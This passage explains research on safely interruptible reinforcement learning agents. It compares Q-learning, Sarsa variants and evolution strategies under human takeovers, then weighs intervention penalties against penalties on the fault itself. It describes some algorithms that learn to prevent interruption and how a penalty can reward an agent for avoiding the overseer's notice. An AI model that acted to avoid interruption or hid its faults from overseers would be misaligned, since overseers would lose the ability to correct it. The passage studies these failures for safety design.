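I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy that the agent must then follow, and π is its own policy. The factor θ_t limits how often an interruption takes effect. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and π_INT, some sequence of θ_t rises to 1 while π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions.

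Q-learning has this property if the agent explores enough. Suppose that at N a human overrides the move to G with probability θ and sends the robot out of the building for a reward of 0. Q-learning learns a value for each move but uses only the higher one to update the value of going to N, which stays at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the action actually taken next, even if the human chose it. The value of going to N is then 9(1 − θ), so Sarsa switches to the long route once θ exceeds 19%. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

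The guarantee requires the agent to keep observing where the overridden actions lead, so interruptions must sometimes fail even after the operator has pressed the button. One schedule in the paper is θ_t = 1 − c′/log t, where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. After a million steps, about 7% of stop commands would still fail with c′ = 1, and about 0.7% with c′ = 0.1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses similar schedules but points out that they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so schedules that rise faster may work in practice.

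El Mhamdi and colleagues also show that the guarantee for one agent does not extend to several agents that learn together. Each agent's results depend on what the others do, so interrupting one agent changes what another learns. The guarantee can fail for agents that observe only their own actions, even in games with a single state. If the agents receive a signal whenever an interruption occurs, the program can restore the guarantee by removing certain observations. However, Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted experience can itself introduce a bias.

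### Which algorithms adapt to changed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that replaces an agent's chosen action with another. It adds to the Markov decision process a function that specifies the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. This model covers human takeovers, safety constraints and damage to the agent's motors.

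Among the four algorithms they compare, Virtual Sarsa looks ahead with the agent's own policy, like the repaired version above, and Empirical Sarsa uses the executed actions. The evolution strategy tries variations of a policy and keeps those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | What it accounts for | Acted to prevent interruption | Avoided self-damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no modifications | no | no |
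| Virtual Sarsa | no modifications | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | modifications of later actions | yes | yes |
| Evolution strategy | all modifications | yes | yes |

The last two columns come from two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent, and in the other, the agent could collect a small reward that made its later actions unreliable. No algorithm behaved as desired in both, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful changes. The proofs cover learners that store their values in a table. Empirical Sarsa's objective sometimes has no solution.

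In a further test, the reward had a flaw that a supervisor was checking for, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned less than the other two. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may still be preferable, because their behaviour made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a high-scoring policy can be safely interruptible. The evolution strategy's results show that such methods are not by default.

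For Q-learning, the outcome depends on which action the program records. If it records the executed action, as Wu and colleagues do, Q-learning ignores the takeover itself. If it records the action the agent proposed, as Saunders and colleagues do, Q-learning adapts to the human's response, because that response becomes part of the transition. Langlois and Everitt suggest that a designer could get the desired behaviour in both grid worlds by recording proposed actions where the agent should learn from the modification and executed actions where it should not. The designer has this choice only if the modification depends solely on the state and the agent's action probabilities in that state.

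However, recording the executed actions doesn't cancel a penalty. Q-learning doesn't account for whether the overseer changed an action, but it learns from every recorded reward, so an agent that loses 10 reward at each takeover is no longer indifferent to takeovers.

### Whether the agent should care about interventions

Safe interruptibility assumes that the designer's reward is correct. This holds in the warehouse, where the robot should keep fetching boxes however often the rain interrupts it. The reward is incorrect in the hospital, but a safely interruptible Q-learner would still rate the corridor at 9, whereas a penalty of 2 would make it take the other route.

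The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid interventions. A policy's return rises by c for every discounted intervention it avoids, whether because it behaves better or because the overseer no longer notices the fault. The penalty alone does not distinguish these cases, so raising c strengthens both incentives. A higher c also makes help less attractive when the agent needs it.

A designer can reduce this conflict by penalising the fault instead of the intervention. If the objections in the hospital reveal the problem with the trolleys to the designer, the program can subtract the estimated harm h from the reward each time the robot enters N, whether or not anyone is watching. Takeovers can then carry no penalty, and Q-learning on the executed actions will be unaffected by them. The robot no longer gains an advantage from unwatched places, but someone has to work out what the objections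 were about.

A classifier trained on the overseer's objections could apply the penalty automatically at every step, much as the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues checked every frame. It would correct for the overseer's uneven attention in situations it had learned to recognise. It would also reproduce the overseer's caution and personal strategy, because its training labels reflect both.
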